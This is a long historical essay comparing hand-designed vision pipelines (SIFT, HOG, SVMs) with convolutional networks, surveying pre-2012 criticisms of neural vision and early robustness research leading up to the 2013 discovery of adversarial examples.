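# Early Warnings That Neural Vision Was Fragile, and the Discovery of Adversarial Examples in 2013

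## Hand-designed features, learned features and four meanings of "fragile"

Image classification means naming what a photograph shows, usually by choosing from a fixed list of categories. A computer receives the photograph as a grid of numbers, and two pictures of the same thing can have very different grids. If a dog stands ten pixels further left, for example, most of the numbers around it change. For roughly a decade before 2012, most vision researchers handled this by designing features, which are measurements of the image that stay about the same when an object moves or the light shifts. They then trained a fairly simple classifier on those measurements. A minority trained convolutional networks, which learn the measurements during training. Many of the other researchers considered these networks unprincipled and unreliable.

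Neural networks won the field's main competition in 2012. At the end of 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make accurate networks misclassify photographs with changes that a person could hardly see. To judge whether the critics had foreseen this, and whether the systems they preferred would have held up any better, we need to know how the two kinds of system work and what people meant when they called one of them fragile.

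### One photograph in a hand-designed pipeline

Yann LeCun's *Learning Hierarchies of Invariant Visual Features*, a set of lecture slides from about 2009, shows the usual design as a hand-crafted feature extractor followed by a trainable, general-purpose classifier. LeCun had been developing convolutional networks since the late 1980s and wanted to replace this design, but his description of it is fair. Suppose the input is a photograph of a dog, 500 pixels on each side.

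The best-known extractor was SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, which Lowe (2004) described in full in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*. SIFT blurs the image by increasing amounts, subtracts each blurred copy from the next, and looks for points in the resulting stack that are brighter or darker than all 26 of their neighbours (eight at the same level of blur, nine at the level above and nine below). Because the search covers many levels of blur, it tends to find the same points in an enlarged or shrunken copy of the image. SIFT then finds the dominant edge direction around each point and measures everything else relative to it, so the measurements stay largely unchanged when the image is rotated.

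SIFT then describes the point by sampling a 16-by-16 patch around it, dividing the patch into a 4-by-4 array of subregions, and adding up how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each subregion. This gives a vector of 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers, which SIFT scales to a fixed length to cancel changes in contrast. It then caps every entry at 0.2 and rescales the vector, so that one strong edge cannot dominate. Lowe got about 2,000 such descriptions from a typical image of this size. He chose the cap and the 4-by-4 layout by experiment, so "hand-designed" means that a person, rather than a training algorithm, chose the recipe with the help of some data.

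Lowe's recognition system matched these descriptions one by one against stored views of particular objects. This works for a specific cereal box but much less well for a broad category such as "dog". For categories, researchers clustered the descriptions from many training images into a vocabulary of typical patches, known as visual words. They then replaced each description in a new photograph with its nearest word and counted how often each word occurred. *The devil is in the details* (Chatfield, Lempitsky and colleagues, 2011) calls this histogram of quantized local features the standard method, which newer encodings were trying to beat. The clustering uses training images but ignores their labels.

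HOG, the histogram of oriented gradients, uses neither keypoints nor a vocabulary. Dalal and Triggs introduced it in 2005 in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* and tested it on pedestrians. HOG lays a grid of small cells over the image, builds a histogram of edge directions in each cell, normalizes the contrast within overlapping blocks of cells, and joins the results into one long list. Dalal and Triggs found that performance depended on several of these choices, including fine divisions of direction, fairly coarse divisions of space and good contrast normalization.

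Either way, the photograph is now a list of numbers, **x**, and the last stage, a support vector machine (SVM), classifies it. This is the only stage that learns from labels. A linear SVM computes a score **w** · **x** + b, a weighted sum plus a constant, and labels the photograph "dog" if the score is positive. Training picks the weights so that the boundary between labelled dogs and everything else has the widest possible margin on both sides, with a penalty for examples that fall on the wrong side. Other versions replace the weighted sum with a measure of similarity to stored training examples. With a thousand categories, it was common to train one SVM per category and choose the category with the highest score.

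### The same photograph in a convolutional network

A convolutional network starts from the pixels. The small example in LeCun's slides takes a 32-by-32 image and moves six filters across it. Each filter is a 5-by-5 block of weights. At every position, the network multiplies the pixels by the weights and adds up the products, producing a 28-by-28 map of where that filter's pattern occurs. A pooling step then summarizes each 2-by-2 square of the map as one number, so small shifts of the object matter less. The network repeats both steps, now producing twelve maps, and ends with a hundred units followed by ten outputs, one per category.

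Nobody specifies what the filters detect. The training program runs the network on a labelled image, compares the output with the label, and uses a procedure called backpropagation to calculate how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger or smaller. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. After many images, the first-layer filters often resemble edge detectors, much like those SIFT's designer wrote by hand.

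| Stage | Hand-designed pipeline (SIFT, visual words, SVM) | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Local measurement | Edge directions, fixed by researchers | Filters, learned from labelled images |
| Tolerance of small shifts | Sums within subregions, fixed by researchers | Pooling, in a layout fixed by researchers |
| Larger patterns | Visual words, from clustering without labels | Further filters, learned from labelled images |
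| Decision | SVM, learned from labelled images | Final layer, learned from labelled images |

Hand-designed and learned vision systems have more in common than the dispute between their supporters suggests. LeCun described both as combinations of filters, a non-linear step, pooling and a classifier. In that scheme, SIFT is a single round of filtering and pooling with fixed filters, while a convolutional network stacks several rounds and trains them all. If the weakness that Szegedy and colleagues found comes from something the two designs share, hand-designed systems should have it too.

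### How the contest on accuracy ended

Before 2012, whether hand-designed or learned features worked better depended heavily on the number of labelled images. LeCun's slides include an example of each outcome. On Caltech-101, a collection of web photographs with only 30 training images for each of 101 categories, a convolutional network recognized 26.0% of test images, while a pipeline of SIFT features and an SVM recognized 66.2%. On handwritten digits, where labelled examples were plentiful, a convolutional network had an error rate of 0.62%, compared with 1.40% for an SVM.

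The labelled images came from ImageNet, a database of millions of photographs labelled by hand. From 2010 its makers ran an annual contest on a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. The usual score was top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among a system's five best guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the entries year by year. A team from the electronics company NEC won in 2010 with an error of 28.2%, using an SVM with SIFT and a second hand-designed feature. Xerox's research centre in Europe won in 2011 with an error of 25.8%, also using SVMs.

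In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet competition with a convolutional network that had 60 million learned parameters, later known as AlexNet. Its top-5 error was 16.4%, or 15.3% when the team trained with extra data. The next three teams, from the University of Tokyo, Oxford and Xerox, used hand-designed features and had errors of 26.2%, 27.0% and 27.1%. The following year the vast majority of entries used convolutional networks. By 2015 the winning error was 3.57%, below the roughly 5% that *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives for a trained person. The organizers retired the classification track after the 2017 winner reached 2.25%.

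All of these are averages over photographs that nobody had tampered with.

### The vocabulary of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term, and its definition has changed little since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one.

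Researchers make "slightly" exact by setting a perturbation budget, written ε. Let x be an image that the classifier f labels correctly, and let r be the list of changes to its pixel values. The attack succeeds if f(x + r) differs from f(x) and no entry of r exceeds ε in absolute value. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by up to eight steps, or about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120, for example, could end up anywhere from 112 to 128. But the attacker can change every value at once, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them.

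Szegedy and colleagues used another measure, looking for the change with the smallest overall length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. This measure allows a large change at a few pixels if the rest stay the same. A limit stated in one measure does not convert neatly into the other, which makes experiments harder to compare.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights. This is a great advantage against a neural network, because backpropagation, the method used to train the network, works on pixels as well as on weights. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates how to change each pixel to raise the error. A pipeline with visual words is harder to attack this way. Replacing a description with its nearest word is an all-or-nothing step, and most small changes to the image leave the word the same, so the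 attacker gets no signal about how to change the pixels.

An attack transfers when it was built against one model but also works on another. This matters in practice because an attacker without access to the target can train a substitute, build an attack against it, and then use that attack on the target. If the same altered image fools models that different people trained on different data, bad luck in one training run is also a poor explanation for the fragility.

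### What "fragile" can mean

Some complaints about neural networks concerned training. In this sense, a method is fragile if it works only with the right tricks, or only for the people who know them. In an example from LeCun's slides, a system with learned filters recognized 16% of Caltech-101 test images, and adding one step, which replaced negative filter outputs with their absolute values, raised that to 51%. Someone who left the step out could reasonably have concluded that learned features were hopeless. Hand-designed pipelines had a similar problem. According to the abstract of *The devil is in the details*, missing details and different tuning made it impossible to compare the new encodings directly.

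Overfitting to a dataset is a separate failing. In the simplest case, a model memorizes its training images and does badly on new ones, which a held-out test set will reveal. A model can also learn patterns specific to the whole collection, such as boats always appearing on water, and a test set gathered in the same way won't reveal that. Russakovsky and colleagues cite 2011 work by Torralba and Efros on the need to examine the bias in any standardized dataset. That concern applies to an SVM on SIFT features as much as to a neural network.

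Natural robustness is accuracy under changes that nobody designed to cause errors, such as a new viewpoint, worse light or a noisy camera. SIFT was known for this kind of robustness. Lowe rotated, resized and distorted 32 photographs, added random noise, and checked whether SIFT found and described the same points as before. SIFT still matched more than half of the descriptions correctly when a flat surface was tilted by 50 degrees. With random noise of up to 10% of the brightness range at every pixel, it still assigned the right orientation to 95% of the points it found again.

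Noise of 10% is about 25 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, three times the budget of 8/255. SIFT's tolerance of that noise does not show that it would withstand an attack of the smaller size, because worst-case robustness is accuracy when an opponent picks the most damaging change within the budget. Random noise raises some pixels and lowers others, so its effects on a weighted sum largely cancel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the expected effect is zero. An opponent chooses the direction at every pixel so that the effects add up. Lowe did notice that keypoints lying close together were "quite unstable to small perturbations of the image", but he treated this as a question of how finely to sample, and his tests involved no opponent.

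Worst-case robustness implies some natural robustness, because a model that withstands every change of up to eight steps in pixel values also withstands random noise of that size. It implies little about robustness to a new viewpoint, which can change pixel values by a hundred steps or more. A system can therefore do well on either kind of robustness and badly on the other.

### Two claims and the evidence they need

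One claim is that the 2013 results vindicated the skeptics who had argued against neural networks for recognition. To support this fully, a skeptic would have to have predicted before December 2013 that tiny, deliberately chosen changes would defeat a network that was accurate on ordinary images. Skeptics who wrote that networks were hard to train or needed too much data described real but different problems. The complaint that nobody could say what a network had learned, and that its behaviour away from the test images was therefore unpredictable, comes closer and partly supports the claim.

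The skeptics also recommended an alternative, pipelines built on hand-designed features such as SIFT. If those pipelines fail in the same way as neural networks, the 2013 results gave no reason to prefer them.

The parity claim holds that hand-designed pipelines were just as attackable as deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues gave it early support by observing that linear classifiers share a flaw that people often blamed on deep networks. The linear SVM in a hand-designed pipeline is such a classifier, but its input is SIFT or HOG features, and an attacker can change only the pixels. The features might absorb small pixel changes or magnify them, since a change too small to see can still move a description from one visual word to another. An experiment on a linear classifier that takes raw pixels as input cannot show which happens.

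Direct evidence would come from attacking complete pipelines of both kinds, using the same images and attack budget, and reporting each pipeline's accuracy before the attack. The attacks would also need to be equally well suited to each pipeline. White-box attacks normally follow gradients, which visual words hide, so a pipeline that uses visual words may withstand an attack only because the attack was designed for a different kind of system.

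The two claims are at least partly compatible. Skeptics may have been right that nobody understood the networks well enough to trust them, and wrong to think that their own systems were safer. Hand-designed pipelines could also be vulnerable without being "just as attackable". If fooling them takes larger changes to an image than fooling a network does, the skeptics' alternative had some advantage.

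## What critics of neural vision wrote and said before 2012

Little of the skeptics' case survives in their own words, which makes it hard to judge whether they foresaw the 2013 results. Much of what we know of it comes from talks between 2007 and 2010 in which LeCun listed their objections in order to answer them. The rest is mainly recollection from after 2012, when neural networks had already beaten the alternatives. Critics were probably raising the objections LeCun listed, since he was answering them at the time, but his wording is a poor guide to how well they argued them.

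### A paper withdrawn from CVPR

Early in 2012, some months before AlexNet, LeCun withdrew a paper from CVPR, the leading computer vision conference. In a letter to the program chairs that soon circulated online, he complained that the reviewers were ignorant of his kind of method or hostile to it, and said he would stop submitting to vision conferences. He was especially astonished that they considered it a weakness for the system to learn all its features. The letter gives the reviewers' objection in LeCun's words, and he was angry when he wrote it.

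The paper was very probably *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers* (Farabet, Couprie and colleagues, 2012), which LeCun co-wrote and which appeared online that February. It describes a program that labels every pixel of a photograph with the kind of object it belongs to. A convolutional network computes features for regions of several sizes around each pixel. Separately, the program groups similar pixels into segments, with small segments nested inside larger ones. A classifier then estimates which categories each segment contains, and the program picks a set of segments that covers the image. The abstract presents it as an advantage that the method "alleviates the need for engineered features". The International Conference on Machine Learning published the paper the same year, so the resistance may have been stronger among vision researchers than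 among machine learning researchers.

In a version of the story that Hinton has told since, one reviewer objected that a system that learns everything teaches us nothing about vision. This is a second-hand recollection, but the objection is reasonable. Many vision researchers wanted to find out which measurements make recognition possible. When Dalal and Triggs reported that HOG needed fine divisions of direction and good contrast normalization, other researchers could use that finding in their own systems. They could not get anything comparable from a network with a higher score and thousands of unexplained weights. The objection is about what counts as a scientific result, so it would apply even to a network that never made a mistake.

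Others remember the same mood but say less about the arguments. In a memoir reposted by MarketNews, the author, apparently the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, remembers that many people in vision were skeptical and that deep learning papers had trouble getting into the conferences. In *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, published in The Gradient, Yuille and Liu write that the vision community was "fairly skeptical" until AlexNet. Their recollection may be imprecise, since they date AlexNet's victory to 2011, a year too early. They also complain that it has since become difficult to publish anything that doesn't involve neural networks.

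Some of the hostility to neural networks was older than the systems the skeptics were defending. LeCun told Communications of the ACM about a paper by Hinton, written in coded language to get around a "taboo" on neural networks. LeCun read it before he met Hinton in 1985, years before anyone was using SVMs.

A vision researcher makes the case firsthand in *Deep Learning*, an undated essay on a McGill University website, but wrote it after the networks had taken over. The essay describes papers "replete with hacks that few care to analyze or really understand" and asks why the field has abandoned old-fashioned science. People may well have been saying this in 2010, but a later essay can't prove it. None of these accounts includes a signed objection from Jitendra Malik, Alexei Efros, Andrew Zisserman or David Forsyth, all leading vision researchers at the time, and it would be unfair to attribute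 one to them because of their associates' views.

### No guarantee of the solution found

The objection with the best evidence from the time concerns training. Training a classifier means searching for the weights that give the lowest error on the labelled examples, usually with some penalty for extreme weights. We can picture the error as the height of a landscape in which each position is one choice of weights. For a standard SVM, the landscape is convex, meaning that it forms a single bowl. The search can reach the lowest point from any starting position, and one can prove that no better solution exists. A neural network's landscape can have many valleys, and a program that always moves downhill may stop in a poor one, with no way to detect that a better one exists.

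LeCun (2007), in *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, a talk on this dispute, showed that even a network with two weights can have a non-convex loss landscape. His example had one input, one hidden unit and one output, and had to output 0.5 for an input of 0.5 and −0.5 for an input of −0.5. Without the non-linear step, the network just multiplies its input by two weights in turn. Setting both weights to 1 solves the task perfectly, and so does setting both to −1. Halfway between these solutions both weights are 0, so the output is always 0 and wrong by 0.5 each time. In a convex landscape, a point halfway between two lowest points can't be higher than they are, but here it is. The slope at that point is also zero, so a training program that follows the slope would never change the weights if it started there.

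LeCun summarized the reaction to such networks, from the mid-1980s on, as "many people are afraid of the lack of convergence guarantees". He joked that the machine learning community was suffering from "acute convexivitis" and treated convexity as a virtue in any new model. He pointed out that researchers in speech and handwriting recognition had used non-convex models for years because they worked better. In 2006, Collobert, Bottou and Weston even made SVMs faster and more accurate by giving up convexity.

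LeCun's main answer was empirical. He argued that in a large network many of the valleys are about equally good, so it hardly matters which one the training program finds, and repeated runs give very consistent results. But he conceded that training was unreliable for small networks, particularly those with just enough units for the task. He advised making the network much larger than necessary and restraining its weights, a lesson he credited to SVMs. In later slides titled *Can Robots Learn to See?*, he admitted that training worked well for convolutional networks "for reasons that are not well understood theoretically".

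The skeptics were right that neural network training came with no guarantee of finding the best solution, but they had less reason to think that their own systems provided one. In a pipeline with visual words, only the final SVM's training problem is convex. The clustering step that builds the vocabulary can produce different vocabularies from different starting points. Lowe settled the recipe for SIFT features by experiment, with no proof that it is the best one.

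Even where the guarantee from convex training holds, it covers only error on the training examples. Supporters of SVMs also relied on mathematical results called VC bounds, which limit how far a classifier's average error on new examples can exceed its training error, as long as both sets come from the same source. LeCun classed reliance on these bounds as "denial", because they don't show that a classifier can represent a difficult task efficiently. The bounds also don't cover an attacker's altered photographs, which don't come from the same source as the training photographs. A classifier can have a low average error on ordinary photographs even if every one of them has a nearly identical neighbour that the classifier gets wrong. A skeptic who insisted on convex training and VC bounds would therefore have had no protection against what Szegedy and colleagues later found, and no particular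 reason to expect it.

The SVM's margin comes closer, since it measures how far the training examples lie from the decision boundary. But in a hand-designed pipeline, that distance is between lists of features, so we can't infer from a wide margin how many pixels an attacker would have to change, or by how much.

### "Only Yann can do it"

Critics also complained that neural networks worked only for the people who built them. LeCun put this on one of his 2007 slides as "Only Yann can do it", added "(NOT!)", and cited Mike O'Neill, who had published a handwriting network on a website for programmers, as a counterexample. O'Neill's success showed that an outsider could make the method work, but not that it was easy. Hinton later gave the skeptics some support. In an interview quoted in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, he says that in the 1990s other methods were easier for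 a novice to apply and "did as well or better than neural nets on many problems".

Designing a network also involved many choices that nobody could justify from theory, such as how many layers to use, how large to make the filters, and whether pooling should take the average or the maximum. In *Can Robots Learn to See?*, LeCun tested some of these choices on Caltech-101, where an ordinary convolutional network had done far worse than SIFT features with an SVM. He first attributed this to the network having too many parameters to learn from so few examples, but then added "or so we thought".

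His doubts came from experiments on a simpler system with a single stage of learned filters. Taking the absolute values of the filter outputs again made the largest difference, and normalizing contrast then raised accuracy from 50.0% to 54.2%. With an SVM as the final classifier, learned features reached about 65%, about the same as SIFT. The methods were therefore partly responsible for a problem that had been blamed on the data.

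In the same experiments, LeCun found that random filters worked "as well as anything" once those steps were in place, a result that a skeptic could have used. The system still needed labelled images to train its final classifier, but on this dataset it gained little from learning its filters. Most of the improvement came from steps the researchers had chosen by hand, so the learned system looked rather like the hand-designed pipelines it was supposed to replace.

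This complaint also had a theoretical side. Tom Mitchell, who wrote a standard machine learning textbook, tells LeCun in *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the history of the field, that speakers in the 1990s took care to call their work "principled Bayesian methods" to set it apart from engineering with gradients. Bayesian methods assign probabilities to hypotheses and update them by fixed rules, so a researcher can say what each number means, which wasn't possible for the weights inside a neural network.

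LeCun made similar accusations himself. LeCun (2008) said in *End-to-End Learning* that "we know" the methods then under development "are hacks", and that some papers at the main machine learning conferences took the field backward. When critics later accused deep learning of being alchemy, he replied in *Yann Response* that the telescope had come before the theory of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. That is a fair defence of using a method before anyone can explain it, but in making it he also conceded that nobody could yet explain deep learning.

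### The network that was supposed to find tanks

In the usual version of the best-known cautionary tale about neural networks, an army trains a network to spot tanks among trees. The network works perfectly on the test photographs but fails in use. Someone then notices that the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

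The story's details change from one telling to the next. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, a set of slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a network that was supposed to tell tanks from trucks in aerial photographs but learned about parking lots instead. The slides list this under "Apocrypha", beside memories of first learning about neural networks in a cognitive science course in the early 1990s, so the story may have circulated well before the disputes of 2007 to 2012. Neither version includes a researcher, an army unit, a date or a publication that would let anyone check it. It is safest to treat the story as a legend, and as evidence of what people worried about rather than of what any network did.

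Critics were right to worry about this. A network that relied on backgrounds, such as the water around boats, would be overfitting to its dataset. An SVM on SIFT features could make the same mistake, since SIFT features capture background edges, such as those of a parking lot, just as a network does.

The tank story is the complaint closest in spirit to the 2013 discovery, because in both cases a network scores well for reasons that have little to do with what a person sees in the picture. But the story implies that the network will fail on tanks photographed in different weather, and that better photographs would fix the problem. It gives no reason to expect that an invisible change to a tank photograph the network already gets right could make the network get it wrong.

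### Were the networks really forsaken?

The account of a small group of neural network researchers whom everyone else ignored comes largely from those researchers. In a 2015 review in *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that convolutional networks had been "largely forsaken by the mainstream computer-vision and machine-learning communities" until the 2012 ImageNet competition. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had been working on deep networks since the early 1990s, immediately called the statement misleading in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* (2015).

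Schmidhuber's main example was a traffic-sign recognition contest at the 2011 International Joint Conference on Neural Networks, which a committee of convolutional networks from his group won. By his account, it was twice as good as people and three times as good as the nearest competing program, which LeCun had co-written. He also lists three contests in 2009 that researchers won with the help of convolutional networks, and two wins on medical images in 2012. He describes the network that won ImageNet as "very similar" to his group's system of the year before.

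Neural vision also had commercial successes. LeCun's slides from about 2010 mention cheque-reading systems that AT&T, Lucent and NCR deployed from 1996, and Google's use of convolutional networks to find the faces and licence plates it had to remove from Street View. "Forsaken" therefore seems the wrong word, since several of the world's largest companies were using the technology.

Schmidhuber was defending his own group's priority, though, and his examples don't quite address the claim about mainstream vision research. The traffic-sign contest took place at a conference for neural network researchers, who already believed in the approach. Traffic signs are also an unusually favourable subject because they are flat and come in a limited number of standard designs, and a contest can supply many labelled examples of each. LeCun himself had said in 2007 that convolutional networks recognized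 objects well when there were few categories and "lots of training samples". A skeptic in 2011 could accept the contest result and still doubt that a network could recognize a thousand kinds of object in ordinary photographs, which nobody had shown until the ImageNet entry of 2012.

In 2007, LeCun described his opponents as choosing between "defeatism", or engineering features separately for each task, and "denial", or believing that SVMs could already do everything. Few people would describe their own position that way, which is a reason to be cautious about the winners' descriptions of the skeptics. Hinton's concession about the 1990s suggests a more ordinary explanation, that many researchers tried the available methods and kept what worked, which on Caltech-101 was SIFT by a wide margin.

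### Sorting the complaints

The table below sorts the objections by what they claimed would go wrong. Several are not about fragility at all.

| Complaint about networks | Who recorded it, and when | Meaning of "fragile" |
|---|---|---|
| Training may settle on a poor solution, with no guarantee | LeCun, 2007, answering critics | Unreliable training |
| Only specialists can make them work | LeCun, 2007, answering critics | Unreliable training |
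| They have too many parameters for small datasets | LeCun, about 2010, on his own results | Overfitting |
| They learn the background instead of the object | *Notes on "Intriguing Properties"*, 2014, retelling an older story | Overfitting to a dataset |
| They are full of hacks that nobody analyses | *Deep Learning*, after the networks had won | Unreliable training, in part |
| They are not "principled" | Mitchell, recalling the 1990s | None; a complaint about theory |
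| Learned features are a weakness, or teach us nothing about vision | LeCun's letter, 2012; Hinton's later account | None; a complaint about understanding |

None of these critics warned that a network might misread a photograph after a change too slight to see, or that an opponent might choose the change. Those whose words have survived also did not complain that networks coped badly with noise or a new viewpoint, which would have been a claim about natural robustness. The complaint that "nobody knows what these things have learned" arguably applies to every later surprise equally, so it would have given someone who held that view in 2010 no reason to look for sensitivity to small changes rather than any other weakness.

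LeCun gave the one explicit warning about small changes to the input. In *Can Robots Learn to See?* he discussed sparse coding, a method that describes each patch of an image as a combination of a few patterns from a learned dictionary. Finding the combination requires solving an optimization problem for every patch. LeCun noted that the solutions were "very unstable", because a small change in the patch could cause a large change in the combination. This can happen when two patterns fit a patch almost equally well, so that a slight change in the patch alters which one is chosen. He checked this by counting how many features changed sign between successive video frames. His remedy was to train an encoder, a simple network that predicts the combination directly. The encoder's features were more stable and gave better recognition on Caltech-101.

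This warning was about natural robustness, since nobody had picked the video frames to cause trouble. In the same slides, LeCun described "the competition" as SIFT features followed by sparse coding, which replaced the older clustering into visual words, and an SVM. If the instability carried over from image patches to SIFT descriptions, which he did not test, it would also have affected some of the strongest hand-designed pipelines of the day, which would have been awkward for the skeptics.

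Researchers at Bell Labs had come closer still, apparently in the early 1990s, with a training method called tangent prop, which LeCun, speaking to Mitchell, credits to his colleague Patrice Simard. It trained a network to classify a handwritten digit correctly and to keep its answer steady when the digit shifted or rotated slightly. Suppose that rotating the image x by a tiny angle changes its pixels in the direction t. The network's output f then changes at the rate ∇f(x) · t, where ∇f(x) lists how strongly the output responds to each pixel. Tangent prop pushes this product towards zero during training. LeCun recalls that it helped convolutional networks a little and non-convolutional ones quite a lot.

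A white-box attacker uses the same list, ∇f(x), but looks for the direction that makes the product largest. Simard and his colleagues chose their directions from the ways handwriting normally varies, such as shifts and rotations. A 28-by-28-pixel digit image can change in 784 independent directions, so steadying the output against six of them leaves it free to respond to the other 778.

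## Laboratory tests of robustness before 2013

The critics' surviving complaints don't mention tiny, deliberately chosen changes, but several laboratories had already run experiments that came close to finding them. Around 1990, neural network researchers tested their own digit readers. Researchers tested hand-designed features under controlled conditions mostly between 2008 and 2011, and many of the features did badly.

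### Running a trained network backwards

White-box attacks rely on backpropagation working on a network's inputs as well as its weights. In the late 1980s, researchers were already using this property to run trained networks in reverse, a technique known as inversion. They kept the weights fixed, chose an output, and searched for an input that would produce it.

Suppose we want an image that a digit-reading network will label "3". Let t be the ideal list of outputs, with a one in the place for "3" and zeros elsewhere, and let E be the squared difference between t and the network's output. We start from some image x and replace it with x − η ∂E/∂x, where ∂E/∂x lists the effect of each pixel on E and η is a small step size. We repeat this until the output is close to t.

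In a Usenet post, *Re: Network Inversion*, Linden (1992) traced network inversion to R. J. Williams, who in 1986 had inverted a network trained on data from NETtalk, a program that learned to pronounce English text. Linden and his colleague Kindermann arrived at inversion independently and tried it on handwritten digits in 1988 and 1989. Linden pointed out that many inputs often lead to the same output, so the search has no single right answer. The search also doesn't force the result to look like a digit.

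Linden also wrote that he and Kindermann had shown in 1989 how easily inversion produces "counterexamples", which lie very near the boundaries between classes. They proposed that a person label each one correctly and add it to the training set, which would move the boundary. This works only if the person can tell what the image shows, so at least some of the counterexamples were presumably readable digits that the network misclassified.

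Kindermann and Linden's inversion method seems to be the closest that early work on networks came to adversarial examples. But an image can lie near the boundary between "3" and "8" and still be far from any digit that someone wrote. To turn inversion into the 2013 attack, a researcher would have had to start from an image that the network already classified correctly and add a penalty to the error E for moving away from it. This would have taken only a few extra lines of code. The main program was already available, since Mamier (1992) had built the inversion method into SNNS, a neural network simulator, in February 1992.

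### Digit readers and rubbish

A digit classifier with ten outputs and no option to reject an input will assign one of ten labels to any image, even one that contains no digit. *Denoising Autoencoders for Overgeneralization in Neural Networks* (2017) gives the example of a linear classifier that has learned to separate zeros from sixes and labels a nine as a six. The boundary divides all possible images between the two categories, including those that resemble neither. An SVM trained on hand-designed features has the same problem.

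Bromley and Denker (1993), in *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*, trained a digit reader on images that were not digits so that it would learn to reject them. Rejection is valuable in mail sorting, for example. If the software cuts a handwritten ZIP code in the wrong place, the digit reader may receive half a 4 joined to half a 7, and passing the envelope to a clerk is much better than guessing. In a doctoral thesis on the subject at the University of Kent, Vasconcelos (1995) listed several papers on how networks could reject "spurious patterns".

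Network researchers knew by the early 1990s that a network could give a confident answer even when the input was not a digit. They trained networks to reject rubbish images, but a network trained on one kind of rubbish would not necessarily reject another, and in 2014 researchers were still producing unrecognizable images that networks labelled with confidence. This remedy also addressed a different fault from adversarial examples. An altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so rejecting it would also be a mistake.

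### Two penalties on sensitivity

Meanwhile, researchers at Bell Labs were trying to make a network's output less sensitive to changes in its input. *Tangent Prop* (Simard, Victorri and colleagues, 1991) begins with a drawing of a curve that passes through four points but is badly wrong between them. If training also fixes the curve's slope at each point, the fit between them improves greatly. The drawing illustrates how a network could be right about every training image and wrong about images close by.

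For digits, they knew some of the slopes in advance, since the output should stay the same as a digit starts to shift or rotate. To find the direction t of a rotation, the program rotates a digit by a tiny angle, finds the difference from the original at every pixel, and divides by the angle. Training then minimizes

E + μ Σ ‖J(x) tᵢ‖²

where E is the usual error, J(x) records how strongly each output responds to each pixel of the image x, and the sum runs over the chosen kinds of distortion. The product J(x) tᵢ is the rate at which the outputs change as distortion i begins. The number μ sets how much steadiness counts against accuracy on the training images, and Simard and colleagues called it "tremendously important".

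Simard and colleagues tested tangent prop on 480 small images of digits, keeping 160 for the test and training on between 10 and 320 of the others. In the main experiment, they penalized sensitivity to horizontal and vertical shifts only, and reported fewer errors on the test digits than with ordinary training. On a toy problem with one input, tangent prop settled after 1,300 passes through the training data, compared with 8,000 for a network trained on extra, slightly distorted copies. They measured accuracy on ordinary digits and training speed, but not how far someone could push the output by changing the pixels in ways other than those shifts.

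Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, did away with the choice of directions. Their method, double backpropagation, minimizes

E + λ ‖∂E/∂x‖²

where ∂E/∂x is the same list of pixel effects that inversion uses and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The name refers to the extra pass that training needs, since the program must now work out how each weight affects the gradient as well as the error.

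A small change of length ε to an image can raise the error by at most roughly ε‖∂E/∂x‖, which an attacker achieves by following the gradient. Double backpropagation shrinks this gradient, so it also reduces the damage that a small attack can do, at least near the training images. After 2013 researchers revived gradient penalties like this one as a defence, for example in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*.

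Drucker and Le Cun aimed instead to lower the error rate on new characters, and they judged their method by that rate. An ordinary test set would hardly have revealed the danger. A random change of length ε typically moves the error by 1/√n as much as the worst change of that length, where n is the number of pixel values. For the 16-by-16 images that Simard and colleagues used to illustrate their method, the worst change is about 16 times as harmful as a typical random one. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the ratio is about 388. The effect was therefore smaller in the small digit images of early research than in the photographs researchers used twenty years later.

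A related paper, *Training with noise is equivalent to Tikhonov regularization*, showed that adding random noise to the training inputs amounts to adding a penalty that favours smooth functions. This result made it easy to think of sensitivity as an average. For researchers who wanted better accuracy on new examples, noise and a gradient penalty were two ways to reduce overfitting.

### Cars and planes under controlled variation

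SIFT had earned its reputation for natural robustness by matching particular objects. It was much less certain that pipelines built on such features could recognize a whole category from any angle, and Caltech-101, the usual benchmark, tested this poorly. *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition* (Jean Ponce, David Forsyth and others, 2006) found that most of the benchmark's images had little clutter and showed the object in the centre, in a stereotypical pose.

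Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008), in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, showed that a benchmark such as Caltech-101 could be misleading. They built a deliberately crude model of V1, the first stage of visual processing in the primate cortex. It applied 96 fixed filters, covering 16 orientations and six spatial frequencies, adjusted the contrast, and passed the results to a linear SVM. It had no component designed to handle changes in an object's position, size or pose. With some simple extra features and 30 training examples per category, it still recognized 67% of Caltech-101 test images, matching or outperforming five leading systems.

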